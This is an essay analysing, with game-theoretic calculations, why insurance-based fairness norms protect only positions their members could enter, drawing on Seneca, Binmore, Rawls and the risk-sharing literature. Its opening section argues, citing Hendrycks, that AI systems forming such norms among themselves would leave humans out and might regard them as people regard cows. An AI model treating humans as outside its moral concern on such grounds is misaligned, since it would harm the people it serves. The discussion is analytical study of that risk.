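# Why fairness based on role reversal protects only those whose position one could occupy

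## The argument and the theory of fairness behind it

In an argument from role reversal, someone deciding how to treat another considers changing places with them. The best-known example is the Golden Rule, to treat others as you would want to be treated. Sometimes the change could really happen. Rich people lose their money and healthy people fall ill, so a rule that protects the poor or the sick is also a kind of insurance for those who now pay for it. In other cases the change can only be imagined. Philosophers and game theorists have used both versions to explain where fairness comes from and what it requires. Both run into difficulty with any being whose place the decider could never take, such as an animal. If people keep a rule because they may need it themselves, that reason doesn't cover misfortunes they could never suffer. The same difficulty applies to artificial intelligence,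 since humans might one day stand to AI systems roughly as animals now stand to humans.

The Roman philosopher Seneca makes an unusually clear appeal to real reversal in Letter 47, written to his friend Lucilius around 64 AD. He approves of Lucilius living on friendly terms with his slaves, and says masters should treat their inferiors as they would want their own betters to treat them. He supports this by showing how fortunes can change. After one disaster, young men of distinguished birth who were serving in the army on their way to the Senate lost everything; one became a shepherd and another looked after a country cottage. Anyone who despises slaves is therefore despising people "to whose estate you may at any time descend". Seneca had also seen a man kept waiting outside the house of Callistus, a former slave whom the man had once put up for sale, while other callers were let in.

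He then anticipates the objection that the reader has no master. "You are still young; perhaps you will have one," he answers. He lists people who fell into captivity late in life, including Hecuba, the queen of Troy, King Croesus of Lydia and the philosopher Plato.

Seneca disputes the reader's claim to have no master rather than calling it irrelevant. His warning about fortune would therefore give no reason for restraint to a master who really could never become a slave. Other reasons in the letter would still apply to that master, since slaves come from the same stock and die on the same terms as he does, and brutal masters turn their slaves into enemies. These are reasons of likeness and prudence, and they don't depend on changing places. The letter also mentions animals, with whom a master cannot change places. Seneca complains that Romans treat slaves like beasts of burden, and he praises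 Lucilius for punishing his own with words alone, because "only dumb animals need the thong", but he never suggests that a master might become an animal.

Slavery is in this sense a *position*, a situation with its own needs and risks that one can describe without saying who is in it. Hunger, captivity and disability are also positions. *Role reversal* is a real or imagined change in which the one who decides becomes the one affected.

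### Binmore's theory of fairness as insurance

The economist and game theorist Ken Binmore has tried to show that the human sense of fairness grew out of risks of this kind. *The Origins of Fair Play* (Binmore, 2007), the printed text of a British Academy lecture, starts with food sharing among animals. An animal that gives some food away on good days and receives some on bad days has in effect insured itself against hunger. Binmore's main example is vampire bats, which are likely to die if they go about sixty hours without feeding. A hungry bat begs from its roostmates, which sometimes regurgitate part of their own meal. Unrelated bats also do this for each other, and a bat is much more likely to help one that has helped it before. Human societies that lived purely by hunting and gathering, from the Kalahari to Greenland, also shared food, especially meat, on markedly equal terms. Binmore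 adds that foragers hoard in secret when they think they can get away with it, and that most of the time they share because their fellows punish those who don't.

An *insurance norm* is a rule of sharing or restraint that people keep because each may later need its protection.

To see what such a rule would contain, Binmore imagines two foragers, Adam and Eve, who look for food separately. On a given day one is lucky and the other unlucky, and each is equally likely to be the unlucky one. They agree on how to divide the food before they know who will be lucky. Self-interest alone then gives each of them reason to care about the unlucky one's share as much as the lucky one's, since either share could turn out to be their own. Binmore calls this real ignorance of one's future luck the *veil of uncertainty*.

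Something still has to enforce the agreement to share, because a lucky forager would do better that day to keep everything, and neither bats nor early humans had courts. Binmore's answer is repetition, which the Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates. Two players can each cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 2; if both cheat, each gets 1; a player who cheats a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. In a single round both will cheat, because each does better by cheating whatever the other does. When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can cooperate until the other cheats and never afterwards. A player who cheats then gains 1 today, by getting 3 instead of 2, but loses 1 at every later meeting, by getting 1 instead of 2. Cheating is therefore worthwhile only if that player expects, on average, fewer than one further meeting.

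The *folk theorem*, which several game theorists found independently in the early 1950s, generalises this result. If players are patient, expect to go on dealing with each other and can see what the others do, they can sustain any arrangement that gives each of them more than the least the others could force on them as punishment. They need no outside authority. They sustain the arrangement through *reciprocity*, which means helping or sparing others because they, or third parties who observe it, will respond in kind. In practice the punishments are mostly small, starting with slightly gruffer greetings, then mockery, with expulsion only as a last resort.

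Countless ways of sharing food are stable in the folk theorem's sense, so the members of a group must settle on one, much as drivers must settle on a side of the road. Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, proposes that fairness evolved as a way for groups without a dominant leader to make this choice. On his view, fairness selects among arrangements that people's power over each other already makes stable, rather than replacing that power.

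The last step uses the American philosopher John Rawls's *original position*, in which, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* entry explains, free and equal persons jointly agree on principles of justice from behind a *veil of ignorance*. The veil hides all knowledge of their personal characteristics and their social and historical circumstances, so that nobody can favour himself when choosing the principles. Binmore thinks the resemblance to his two foragers is not a coincidence. The foragers do not know whether they will be lucky or unlucky, just as the parties behind Rawls's veil do not know whether they will turn out to be Adam or Eve. If evolution equipped people to solve the foragers' problem, it also gave them much of what they need to solve the one Rawls describes.

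Binmore himself points out an awkward gap between the two. A man who uses the original position knows that he is Adam and that he cannot physically become Eve, so, unlike the forager, he is only pretending to be ignorant. Binmore bridges the gap with a story about family feeling and about rules for kin that people mistakenly applied to strangers.

The resulting bargain need not be equal. Binmore derives that, when nothing outside the group enforces the bargain, each person's gain over the status quo is proportional to a "social index", a positive number for how much that person counts in the circumstances. Social psychologists had already arrived at this rule through experiments. In symbols, *g*<sub>A</sub>/*w*<sub>A</sub> = *g*<sub>E</sub>/*w*<sub>E</sub>, where *g* is the gain and *w* the index. If there are 6 units to gain and Adam's index is twice Eve's, he gets 4 and she gets 2. Ślepowroński,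 in *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore*, points out how far this is from Rawls, who designed the original position to keep status out. In Binmore's version, culture sets the indices, and differences of power shape the culture. A being that takes no part in the bargain is in a different and worse situation than someone with a low index, such as Eve, because it has no term in the equation at all.

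### The argument in five premises

The argument about exclusion builds on this theory's idea of an insurance norm and concerns who falls outside it. An *outgroup* here means people or other agents whom one classes as not belonging to one's own group.

1. Some fairness norms persist because each party to them may one day need their protection.
2. A norm that persists for this reason gives its parties no reason to extend it to a position that none of them can enter.
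3. Human beings cannot become animals, or members of some outgroups, and this explains much of their indifference to them.
4. AI systems cannot come to be in the position of human beings.
5. So fairness norms that AI systems form among themselves on this basis would leave human beings out.

The conclusion about AI follows from premises 1, 2 and 4. Premise 3 serves more as evidence, because human treatment of animals and outsiders is the only case where anyone can check whether insurance norms really stop at the limit stated in premise 2. If something else explained that treatment, the conclusion might still be true, but it would lose its main empirical support.

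Premise 2 is also narrower than it may look, because it removes only one reason for protecting a being. A farmer who will never be a pig may still spare one out of pity, or because his neighbours disapprove of cruelty. The words "on this basis" limit the conclusion in the same way, so it does not cover AI systems that treat people well for reasons unconnected with insurance.

The word "cannot" is ambiguous. A Roman senator could not become a Gaul by birth, but he could end up in chains next to one. Whether he could "become" what he despised depends on whether we mean the Gaul's ancestry or the Gaul's situation. For most human outgroups, an insurance norm more plausibly covers the situation, so premise 3 is much safer for animals than for people.

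*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, makes nearly the whole argument. It concerns AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions and deal with people or other systems. Hendrycks argues that reciprocity could well emerge within a community of such agents and leave humans "out in the cold". He also considers the hope that AI agents might adopt a Rawlsian contract, but replies that they might see humans as most humans see cows. People who imagine themselves behind the veil of ignorance rarely consider that they could turn out to be a cow.

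His main reason differs from premise 2, though. He stresses how little humans could offer in return once AI systems are far more capable than they are, and he compares this to how seldom people cooperate with ravens. Premise 2 concerns whether the stronger party might ever need the protection itself. These considerations are separate, since Seneca's slave had little to bargain with although his master might become a slave, while a plough ox is very useful to a farmer who will never be an ox.

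### Why a norm arose, whom it protects and whom it ought to protect

Claims about how fairness began, whom it covers, and whom it should cover each need their own support, though it is easy to infer the second from the first and the third from the second.

How a norm began does not determine whom it covers now. Binmore's own theory depends on this, because he argues that a way of sharing that began within families later spread to strangers. He borrows an example from the zoologist Konrad Lorenz, who watched an inexperienced young jackdaw go through all the motions of bathing on a marble-topped table. Bathing evolved because of water, but the bird did it where there was none. Human fairness could likewise have started as insurance and still appear today in how people treat dogs or cows. Premise 3 therefore needs evidence about what people do now and why, which a plausible account of how fairness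 began cannot provide.

The chance of falling into a position does not guarantee protection for those already in it. Seneca thought any free man might become a slave, yet he wrote that Romans were "excessively haughty, cruel, and insulting" towards their slaves. The economist Seabright (2006) offers a possible reason in *The evolution of fairness norms*, a critical essay on Binmore's book *Natural Justice*. On Binmore's account, a social contract has to offer its worst-off members enough to keep them from leaving, and slaves cannot leave. Seabright suggests that this may be why so many societies between the foragers and the industrial age were so unequal. The argument about exclusion is that insurance protects only those whose position one could occupy, which is compatible with its failing to protect many of them.

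Whom a norm ought to protect is a separate question from whom it does protect. *Contractualist Moral Cognition* (Le Pargneux, 2025), a review of psychological research inspired by social-contract philosophy, distinguishes theories of how moral thinking works from theories of what people ought to do. Binmore considers his own theory descriptive. He says that he has no source of moral authority and that his hopes for a better society are accidents of his personal history. He still hopes that people will use the original position for large social reforms. Ślepowroński doubts that the theory supports this, because Binmore himself warns against applying the rules of small groups to whole societies.

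Even if insurance explains why people neglect pigs, that does not show the neglect is acceptable, because the fact that no farmer will ever feel a pig's pain does not make it milder.

Some philosophers would reject such a sharp distinction. Le Pargneux quotes David Gauthier, who grounds morality in the rational self-interest of people who gain from cooperating, as saying that "morality requires a context of mutual benefit". On that view, a being outside the exchange may well be outside morality too, and an explanation of why people leave it unprotected starts to look like a justification. But this is a substantive claim about what morality is, and none of the five premises includes it.

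### Doubts about the insurance origin

Binmore wants his account to cover all the fairness norms that people successfully use in daily life. Premise 1 is much narrower, and has to be, because the wider claim has drawn serious criticism.

The economist Robert Sugden replied to the lecture in the same volume, using the example of two drivers who approach a crossroads from opposite directions. One wants to go straight on, and the other wants to turn across the first one's path. On Binmore's theory, as Sugden reads it, each driver reconstructs the bargain they would have struck in the original position. In Sugden's experience, however, whoever arrives first goes first, and when there are queues on both roads the drivers take turns. He follows the rule because he expects others to follow it, and he resents people who break it because doing so harms him. The rule probably spread because it is easy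 to learn and fits many situations. Binmore answered that he too thinks social norms mostly evolve gradually, but he maintained that fairness norms are special. He granted that his way of reasoning about them "deserves to be classed as speculative".

Sugden seems right about the crossroads, but his example counts more against the original position than against premise 1. A driver who arrives first one day will arrive second another, so every driver has a use for the rule in both positions. Such a convention also has a limit. It coordinates only those who can learn it and whom others can expect to keep it, so a hedgehog on the same road gets nothing from it.

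Seabright attacks the enforcement step with a dilemma. If foragers could see nearly everything the others did, threats would have been enough to uphold any deal, and they could have chosen the deal by ordinary hard bargaining. A sense of justice would then have been useless or even a handicap. If much went unseen, threats would not have made purely self-interested people share. Someone who found honey alone in the forest, for example, could eat some and hide the rest. Seabright thinks the second case is the true one, and concludes that early humans must have had some genuine disposition to return kindness and avenge cheating, even when doing so did not benefit them. Such a disposition could have evolved because people prefer partners who have it, and a small number of such people gives everyone else a motive to behave like them.

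Binmore notes that nearly all laboratory subjects end up cheating after playing the Prisoner's Dilemma for money about ten times. Seabright accepts this finding but says it holds less well in other games, such as the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing.

If Seabright is right, many people follow fairness norms without considering their own future need. Exchanging positions still matters in his account, because returning a favour well means noticing that you helped me when I was hungry and helping you when you are. But more people benefit than if everyone were purely self-interested. Purely self-interested foragers would rob a passing trader they never expected to see again, and Seabright credits reciprocity with having made first contacts with such strangers possible. Reciprocity would presumably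 do less for a being that can neither do a kindness nor cheat.

Even the insurance explanation of food sharing is disputed. Binmore calls it "relatively uncontroversial" among anthropologists, but *Environmental heterogeneity and commodity sharing in smallholder agroecosystems* lists several competitors, including favouritism towards kin and the display of one's skill at finding food. According to *Modularity of food-sharing networks minimises the risk for individual and group starvation*, foragers commonly give more to the elderly and do not exclude people who take without giving back. Insurance explains the giving to the elderly reasonably well, since old age is a position everyone hopes to reach, but the tolerance of free riders is harder to explain. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* (Debove, Baumard and André, 2017) lists further possible explanations for fairness more generally,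 including empathy, spite and people's freedom to choose whom they cooperate with.

Premise 1 withstands these objections because it is only about some norms, but this restriction weakens later steps of the argument. The less human fairness rests on insurance, the less human indifference premise 3 can explain by the limits of insurance. The conclusion also would not apply to AI systems that acquired their fairness in some other way.

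## Why mutual insurance does not extend to a position no member can enter

A short calculation shows why an insurance norm gives its members no reason to protect a position they can never enter (premise 2), and which facts about the members this result depends on.

### Two parties and no courts

Suppose A and B agree to help each other, and no outsider can enforce the agreement. In each period A needs B's help with probability *p*, and B needs A's help with probability *r*. Helping lowers the giver's payoff by *c* and raises the receiver's by *b*. Both value a payoff one period away at only a fraction *d* of the same payoff today. If either refuses to help, the arrangement ends for good. Binmore finds punishments this severe in the Antwerp diamond market, where traders hand each other stones to examine without a written contract, and anyone who comes under suspicion never trades there again.

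Now B needs help and A has to decide. Helping costs A *c* today but keeps the arrangement alive. In each later period A can then expect to gain *pb* from B's help and to spend *rc* on helping B. That net gain counts *d* times its size if it comes next period, *d*² times if it comes the period after, and so on, and the sum *d* + *d*² + *d*³ + … equals *d*/(1 − *d*). A self-interested A therefore helps only if

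*c* ≤ [*d*/(1 − *d*)] × (*pb* − *rc*).

Let *b* = 10, *c* = 2, *d* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.2. Then *d*/(1 − *d*) is 9, and the result depends on how likely A is to need B.

| A's chance of needing B (*p*) | Value to A of keeping the arrangement | Does A pay 2 to keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 14.4 | Yes |
| 0.10 | 5.4 | Yes |
| about 0.062 | 2.0 | Only just |
| 0.04 | 0 | No |
| 0 | −3.6 | No |

A fairly small chance of needing help is enough to make helping B worthwhile for A. When A's chance is 0.062, B asks for help more than three times as often as A does, but helping is still in A's interest because the benefit of receiving help is five times the burden of giving it.

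Solving the condition for *p* gives *p* ≥ (*c*/*b*) × (*r* + (1 − *d*)/*d*). As A becomes more patient, *d* approaches 1 and this threshold falls, but only as far as *rc*/*b*, which is 0.04 here. If *p* is zero, patience makes things worse, because a patient A gives more weight to the help that B will ask for and never return. Raising *d* from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the last figure in the table from −3.6 to −39.6.

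Whether A helps depends on what he believes *p* to be. A master who wrongly thinks he could never be enslaved acts as if *p* were zero, and Seneca was trying to correct this mistake. Someone who wrongly thinks a misfortune could happen to him will help as readily as someone who correctly thinks so.

Economists have studied bargains of this kind because poor farming communities depend on them. Coate and Ravallion (1993), in *Reciprocity without commitment*, modelled two self-interested households whose incomes vary independently and who cannot formally enforce a contract, and worked out the best arrangement that repeated dealings alone could sustain. They found that a slight fall in the households' aversion to risk may be enough to end an arrangement that had been working well. Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, showed that if people are patient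 enough, anything short of full sharing is wasteful in the long run, while for less patient people partial sharing is the best available. But patience can help only a party that has some risk to insure.

Genicot and Ray (2003), in *Group Formation in Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, put a figure on that risk. In their basic model everyone has a good harvest with the same probability *q*. They measure the need for insurance by θ, the proportion by which extra food is worth more after a bad harvest than after a good one. A group of *n* people can withstand desertion by individuals only if

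θ > (1 − *d*) / [*dq*(1 − *q*<sup>*n*−1</sup>)].

For a pair with *d* = 0.9 and an even chance of a good harvest, a pact to share food holds only if extra food is worth over 44 percent more after a bad harvest than after a good one. If 99 harvests in 100 are good, it has to be worth about twelve times as much. The requirement grows without limit as good harvests approach certainty, so people who never go hungry have no reason to join the pact.

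The economist Marcel Fafchamps writes that mutual aid is strongest in societies where survival is precarious, and that it revives in rich countries during wars and natural disasters. He quotes the anthropologist Evans-Pritchard: "It is scarcity not sufficiency that makes people generous." This pattern supports the insurance account but does not prove it, because hardship could also make people more generous by making them more sympathetic.

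In the two-party case, *p* can be zero because A never falls into need or because B cannot help when A does. Premise 2 covers only the first case. The condition also leaves out any power B has to retaliate. These matters are easier to separate in a larger group, because the people who help A need not be the people A has helped.

### A rule for whoever is in need

In this example, 95 members each have a 10 percent chance of needing help in any period, with *b* and *c* as before. Five other people live alongside them who are always in need and never contribute. The members follow a rule of helping anyone in need, and they split the costs equally.

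In an average period, 9.5 members and all five of the others need help. At a cost of 2 per case, the 14.5 cases cost 29 in total, or about 0.31 per member. Without the five, the total would be 19, or 0.20 per member. Either way, each member can expect to receive help worth 1 per period, so each gains from the rule even when it covers the five.

The members would still gain slightly more by leaving the five out, about 0.11 each per period. Whether they do so depends on how hard it is to identify the five. Members can apply the rule "help whoever is hungry" just by seeing that someone is hungry, but adding "except people who are always hungry" requires knowing each person's history. If acquiring and using that knowledge lowers a member's payoff by more than 0.11 per period, the five keep their protection because the rule applies to a position they happen to be in, even though no member has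 any interest in their welfare. This may partly explain why foragers tolerate people who take food without giving any back.

This protection is fragile, though. An ordinary member has only a one in a thousand chance of needing help in all three of three periods, so anyone who does is about 98 percent likely to be one of the five. Members who watch each other closely enough to punish refusals will notice this without much extra effort. They need to identify the five only once, because the five are always the same people. Leaving them out saves the group 10 per period, which with *d* at 0.9 is worth 100 over time, counting the present period, so even an investigation that took considerable resources could be worthwhile.

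The calculation changes if the members can themselves fall into lasting need. People who can see may go blind, for example, so a rule to support the blind is part of their own insurance, and they have no reason to drop it even if they know exactly who is blind now. Someone blind from birth benefits from the same rule, unless the members take the trouble to separate those who were born blind from those who lost their sight.

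A position that no member can enter and everyone can recognise at a glance has neither of these protections. If the five are horses, the members can identify them without studying their history. The members can then read "whoever is hungry" as "whichever of us is hungry", which saves them the whole 0.11 without giving up any protection of their own.

A single member could not easily drop the five if refusing to help them meant losing the pool, because that member would forfeit about 0.69 in every later period, worth 6.3 today. But the members could change the rule together. Genicot and Ray argue that an informal insurance group has to withstand joint exit by some of its members as well as desertion by individuals, since people who could agree on one arrangement can presumably agree on another.

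In their model, each new member evens out the group's income a little less than the one before. Once the group is large enough, some members who have just had good harvests can therefore keep their food, form a smaller group and lose almost nothing. In one example, a community of ten splits into three groups of three and one person alone, and achieves only 34 percent of the benefit of full sharing among all ten. It would achieve 85 percent if only individuals could desert.

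Everyone in that model is identical, and each of the excluded would have contributed their share. A group has even less reason to keep someone who only receives. According to *Risk Pooling, Risk Preferences, and Social Networks*, informal insurance networks rarely if ever cover a whole community. Genicot and Ray acknowledge other possible reasons, such as kinship, caste and the difficulty of monitoring distant people, and they don't test their own explanation against data.

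Binmore thinks most punishments among insiders are mild for a similar reason, since the next offender may be oneself, a friend or a relative. His extreme example is Napoleon, whom other rulers only exiled to Elba because they could be overthrown too. But comfortable people never expect to steal a pizza, and Binmore thinks this is why California adopted its "three strikes" law, which imposes harsh sentences on repeat offenders. These examples illustrate how the same limit applies within a single society, but they are not evidence for it.

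Mild punishment can also be enough to sustain help. In the two-party example with *p* at 0.2, A gains 1.6 per period from the arrangement. Being excluded for one period means a loss of 1.44 in today's terms, which is too little to make A give up 2, but being excluded for two periods means a loss of about 2.74, which is enough.

### People in lasting need

The five in the example were outsiders from the start, but an argument from evolutionary psychology suggests that reciprocity will also serve a full member badly if he falls into need and never comes out of it. *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1996) begins with the complaint that banks lend only to people who don't need the money. The most desperate applicants are the least likely to repay. Hunter-gatherers with limited time and food faced a similar choice about whom to help. Someone who was about to die, permanently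 disabled or permanently disgraced was a bad "credit risk", so natural selection might be expected to favour "hardhearted abandonment" in some kinds of need.

Temporary trouble is different because a little effort, such as holding out a branch to a drowning person, can soon restore a useful companion. Helping someone in that kind of trouble may even bring a greater return than helping someone who is safe, because the same help means more to them. But nursing someone through months of dangerous illness takes a great deal of effort and may fail.

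The two-party condition gives the same result. Suppose B is so often unwell that A can expect B's help in only one period in twenty. Then A will keep helping only while B needs help in fewer than about 14 percent of periods. If B can never help again, *p* is zero for A, however likely A is to suffer the same illness one day.

Being able to enter a position is not enough to make two people insure each other against it. A might go blind, but B, who is already blind, may be unable to help A when that happens. The other members can make A support B. They might go blind themselves, so they want the rule kept, and they can stop helping A if A breaks it. The pool therefore avoids the banker's paradox by relying on third parties to enforce the rule. The same threat could protect an outsider, but members who cannot enter the outsider's position would lack this motive for making it.

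Village studies suggest that informal insurance serves some people worse than others. Genicot and Ray cite research, including work on Indian villages, in which the poor had only limited insurance against misfortune. This is roughly what the banker's paradox predicts. However, being poor is not the same as being permanently unable to give, and the poor may have fewer connections to begin with.

Tooby and Cosmides think people escaped the paradox partly by becoming hard to replace. If Y provides something that nobody else nearby can, a companion may rescue Y and abandon Z, even though Z provides more. If someone is irreplaceable to you, you have a stake in their survival, which makes you valuable to them in turn, and the attachment can grow from there. Tooby and Cosmides knew of no experiments specifically on the traits this account predicts. The mechanism doesn't require anyone to imagine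 changing places, so it might extend to almost any kind of being, but it protects only the particular individuals whom someone values.

### When refusing an outsider has a price

The calculations assume that members care only about themselves and can see who helps whom, and that nobody punishes a member for turning an outsider away.

A little concern for others is enough to change the result. Suppose A counts each unit of benefit to an outsider as worth some fraction of a unit to A. If help gives the outsider 10 units and takes 2 from A, A will help even at *p* = 0 when that fraction is at least one fifth. If the fraction is lower, A refuses at *p* = 0, however patient A is. Genicot and Ray report that Foster and Rosenzweig added altruism to a model of informal insurance and found, in data from South Asia, that arrangements within families differed from those between families as the model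 predicted.

Mutual insurance protects outsiders as a by-product only when members can observe refusals well enough to punish them but cannot easily tell which of the needy are outsiders. If members cannot tell who has refused help, the insurance breaks down and there is no norm to extend. If they can see everything, the norm is secure, but they can also pick out anyone who will never be of use to them.

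Punishment makes the largest difference, and Sugden's mutual-aid game shows how. Panchanathan and Boyd (2004) formalize the game in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*. In each period, one randomly chosen member of a group needs help, and every other member can give it at some loss to themselves. All members start in good standing. A member who fails to help someone in good standing loses their own, but can regain it by helping later. Refusing to help someone in bad standing does not affect a member's own standing.

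This arrangement gives members no reason to help a being outside the game, because they keep their good standing if they turn it away. It also works against a member who can never help. Panchanathan and Boyd count failures caused by sickness or accident as failures, even when everyone knows the cause, so a permanently incapacitated member would lose good standing at the first call for help and never regain it. Marietta Leina, in a thesis on a related helping game, finds that cooperation can survive when helping is a greater burden for some people than for others. But the threat of exclusion from future help can only affect members who will sometimes need it.

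Panchanathan and Boyd then add a demand unrelated to mutual aid. Before the game starts, each member can pay *C* towards a project that benefits the rest of the group. Members called Shunners pay and then refuse to help anyone who hasn't. Once Shunners are common, people who neither pay nor help cannot spread, provided *C* is less than the long-run value of mutual aid. That value is about 17.9 under one set of the paper's parameters (a group of 100, help that costs 1 and is worth 2, twenty periods on average and a 5 percent rate of failing to help by mistake). The condition doesn't depend on how much the project benefits the group. Exclusion can therefore sustain any behaviour that costs less than membership is worth, including behaviour that harms the group.

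Feeding or sparing outsiders could be such a behaviour. Return to A, with *p* and *r* both at 0.2, and add an outsider who needs A's help with probability *s* and will never return it. If the other members treat a refusal to help the outsider like any other refusal, A's condition becomes

*c* ≤ [*d*/(1 − *d*)] × (*pb* − *rc* − *sc*).

With *s* also at 0.2, the right side is 10.8 and A helps. A would still help if the outsider needed it more often, up to about 69 percent of periods. A still has no chance of ever being in the outsider's position. A helps because A needs the other members and they insist on it.

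Their reason for insisting is harder to find, because it is unclear how such a rule could start. Carrying out the punishment is easier to explain, at least in a large group, since a member who withholds help saves the effort of giving it. But Panchanathan and Boyd found that a few Shunners, who refuse to help neighbours who haven't contributed to the project, cannot establish themselves in a population that already practises ordinary mutual aid. The neighbours see nothing wrong with not contributing, so they regard the refusal as a breach and stop helping the Shunners. The longer mutual aid lasts, the more the Shunners lose, and a slight tendency to live near each other does not make up for the loss.

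A rule to protect outsiders would face further obstacles. The project benefits fellow members, which helps Shunners when they live near each other, but the benefit of protecting outsiders goes to outsiders. Panchanathan and Boyd suggest that competition between groups, or imitation of successful ones, might spread the Shunners' rule where the project brings the group a net benefit. Those processes would tend to work against a rule that burdens the group without benefiting it. If members protected outsiders only for fear of each other, they would also all gain by agreeing to stop, which is the kind of joint change Genicot and Ray had in mind. The same threat of exclusion could just as well sustain a rule that required members to mistreat outsiders. If a group punishes cruelty to beings whose position its members can never enter, something other than insurance must explain why it chose that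 rule.

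## What it means that one could occupy a position

The calculations so far use *p* for A's chance of ever needing protection. In real cases, it is often unclear what *p* should measure. A healthy man of forty might go blind next year. His next child might be blind, or he might already have an undiagnosed eye disease. He could also have been born blind, and he can shut his eyes and imagine being blind. In each of these senses he "could" be blind, but only some of them give him a self-interested reason to keep a rule that protects blind people.

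| Sense of "could" | Example | Self-interested reason? |
|---|---|---|
| A real future prospect | I may go blind | Yes, in proportion to the risk |
| A prospect for one's children or kin | My child may be born blind | Yes, as far as I care about the child |
| Present uncertainty about which class one belongs to | I may already have the disease | Yes, until I find out |
| The thought that one might have been born otherwise | I might have been born blind | No |
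| A pure act of imagination | I picture being blind | No |

### Prospects, relatives and hidden facts

Seneca warned masters that they might yet become slaves. He was appealing to a real future prospect, which is what *p* measures in the earlier formulas.

Evolution gives some reason to expect that few parents are such strict egoists that they ignore what may happen to their children. Under Hamilton's rule, on which Binmore relies, animals should care about a relative in proportion to how closely they are related. A child's reproductive success counts half as much as one's own, and a full cousin's counts one-eighth as much. Suppose A will never need B's help, but A's child will need it with probability *k*, and A values each unit of benefit to the child at *h* units of his own. In the two-party condition, *hk* replaces *p*. With the earlier figures, A helps B only if *hk* is at least about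 0.062. If *h* is a half, the child must need help in about 12 percent of periods, twice the rate that would be enough if A needed the help himself. A cousin would have to need help in about half of all periods. Concern for kin can therefore give A a reason to protect a position he will never enter himself, but that reason weakens quickly for more distant relatives.

Uncertainty about a hidden fact is different because it can end for good. Imagine a hundred people, five of whom have inherited a disease that will disable them later in life. Nobody knows which five, so everyone has a 5 percent chance of being one of them and a reason to support a rule that they will all look after the disabled. If someone then invents a test, 95 people learn that they don't have the disease and lose that reason to support the rule. Binmore's two foragers don't have this problem, because whoever is lucky today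 is just as ignorant about tomorrow. Ancestry can be a hidden fact too, since a man who supports a law against some minority may discover that his grandmother belonged to it, but everyone already knows which species they belong to.

### Binmore's bridge from real to imagined reversal

Binmore's theory starts with positions a person might really come to occupy, but it has to end with people imagining themselves in positions they can't occupy. He gives Adam the name "John" behind the veil of ignorance, but admits that "John knows perfectly well that he is actually Adam" and cannot become Eve. The theory therefore needs an explanation of why a creature that evolved to look after its own future would take this pretence seriously.

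His explanation combines two abilities people already had. Someone who plans ahead weighs the interests of several people he may turn out to be, such as a lucky self and an unlucky one, according to how likely each is. Binmore suggests that these future selves are already a little like different people, since we want different things when tired and hungry than when comfortable and well fed. Members of a family also weigh the interests of several people, but these people have separate bodies, and the weights depend on how closely they are related. To use the original position, Adam only has to replace a future self in his plans with a person in another body, and treat that person much as he would a sister or a cousin.

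But Eve may not be a relative. Binmore thinks people first extended family habits to outsiders who joined the clan by marriage or adoption. If you regularly deal only with relatives, you have no other model for how to behave. Someone might similarly treat a single encounter as the first of many. Both are mistakes, because the person misreads the situation and follows a rule meant for a different one.

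Most such mistakes should be selected against, because a way of behaving that is stable among brothers will normally fail among strangers, who have different incentives. Occasionally the family's way of behaving is also stable among strangers, so that each person does best by keeping to it as long as the others do. The group has then found, by accident, a new way of settling who gets what. Binmore offers this as a guess, and it is hard to see what evidence about early humans could confirm it.

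If he is right, premise 2 still holds as a claim about reasons. The insurance that first made the habit worthwhile gives Adam no reason to treat Eve as a sister when he will never share her situation. He does it out of habit, and the habit lasts because of what he and Eve can now do for each other. But premise 2 becomes a less reliable guide to behaviour, because people may keep applying a rule that began as insurance to someone whose position they could never occupy.

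The practice of treating outsiders as kin probably doesn't extend very far beyond people. Suppose Adam shares food with a stranger and a wild horse as though both were cousins. The stranger can feed Adam in return, and can stop if Adam stops, so the arrangement may be stable. The horse will behave the same way whatever Adam does, so he would do better to keep his food. His habit of feeding it should disappear unless his neighbours punish him for stopping, or the habit harms him so little that selection against it is very weak. Even then, it could last for a long time, just as a jackdaw may go through the motions of bathing on a marble table. Some kindness towards beings that can give nothing back is therefore consistent with Binmore's theory, but the theory gives little reason to expect that kindness to be secure.

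Adam needs the bridge only to support rules about the parts of Eve's life that he will never share, such as childbirth. He can support a rule about hunger without it, since he may come home hungry himself.

### Whether one might have been someone else

Many people find the original position persuasive because nobody chose the circumstances of their own birth. In a 1971 book, David Richards used this idea to decide who should take part in the imagined contract. *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, by the political philosopher Brian Barry, examines his answer. Richards hides from the parties everything about them that is "fortuitous", including their sex, race, class, talents, the age in which they live and whether they prefer asparagus to spinach. He includes people with severe mental disabilities, because a party to the contract might turn out to be "so embodied". But he excludes animals, because whether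 a creature is an animal or a human "is not fortuitous in the same ..." as whether someone is British or American.

Barry doubts that there is any such difference. It may in some sense be an accident, he says, that he is not a slave girl at the court of Rameses II, but then it is equally an accident that he is not a corgi at the court of Elizabeth II. He thinks Leibniz's reply to a man who wished he were king of China applies to both ideas. Leibniz said the man was really wishing that he did not exist and that there were a king in China. If the king would have nothing of the man, such as his body, memories or character, the man gains nothing, however well the king lives.

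Richards could defend part of his distinction by imagining babies swapped at birth. A child born to rich Anglicans could have grown up poor and an atheist while remaining the same child, but no swap could have made that child a corgi. This defence works for class, religion and probably nationality, but not for race, native talents or the century in which someone lives, because a swap would not change those. So the line between what could and could not have been different for the same individual divides the items on Richards's own list, and does not coincide with the line between humans and animals.

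According to Barry, "fortuitous" changes meaning during the argument. At first it means what happens by chance, but later it means whatever ought not to affect how someone is treated. Richards wants moral principles that apply without distinction to everyone in the original position. Applying the same principles without distinction to every creature that can feel would be absurd, so he has to exclude animals. He may have good moral reasons for excluding them, but he did not reach that conclusion by asking who he might have been.

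Even where it makes sense to think that one could have been in another person's position, the thought gives no self-interested reason to treat that person fairly. A rich man who realises that a nurse could have sent him home as a newborn with a poor family is in no more danger of poverty than before. He may feel less entitled to his money and so become generous, but he would be responding morally to luck, not insuring himself against a risk.

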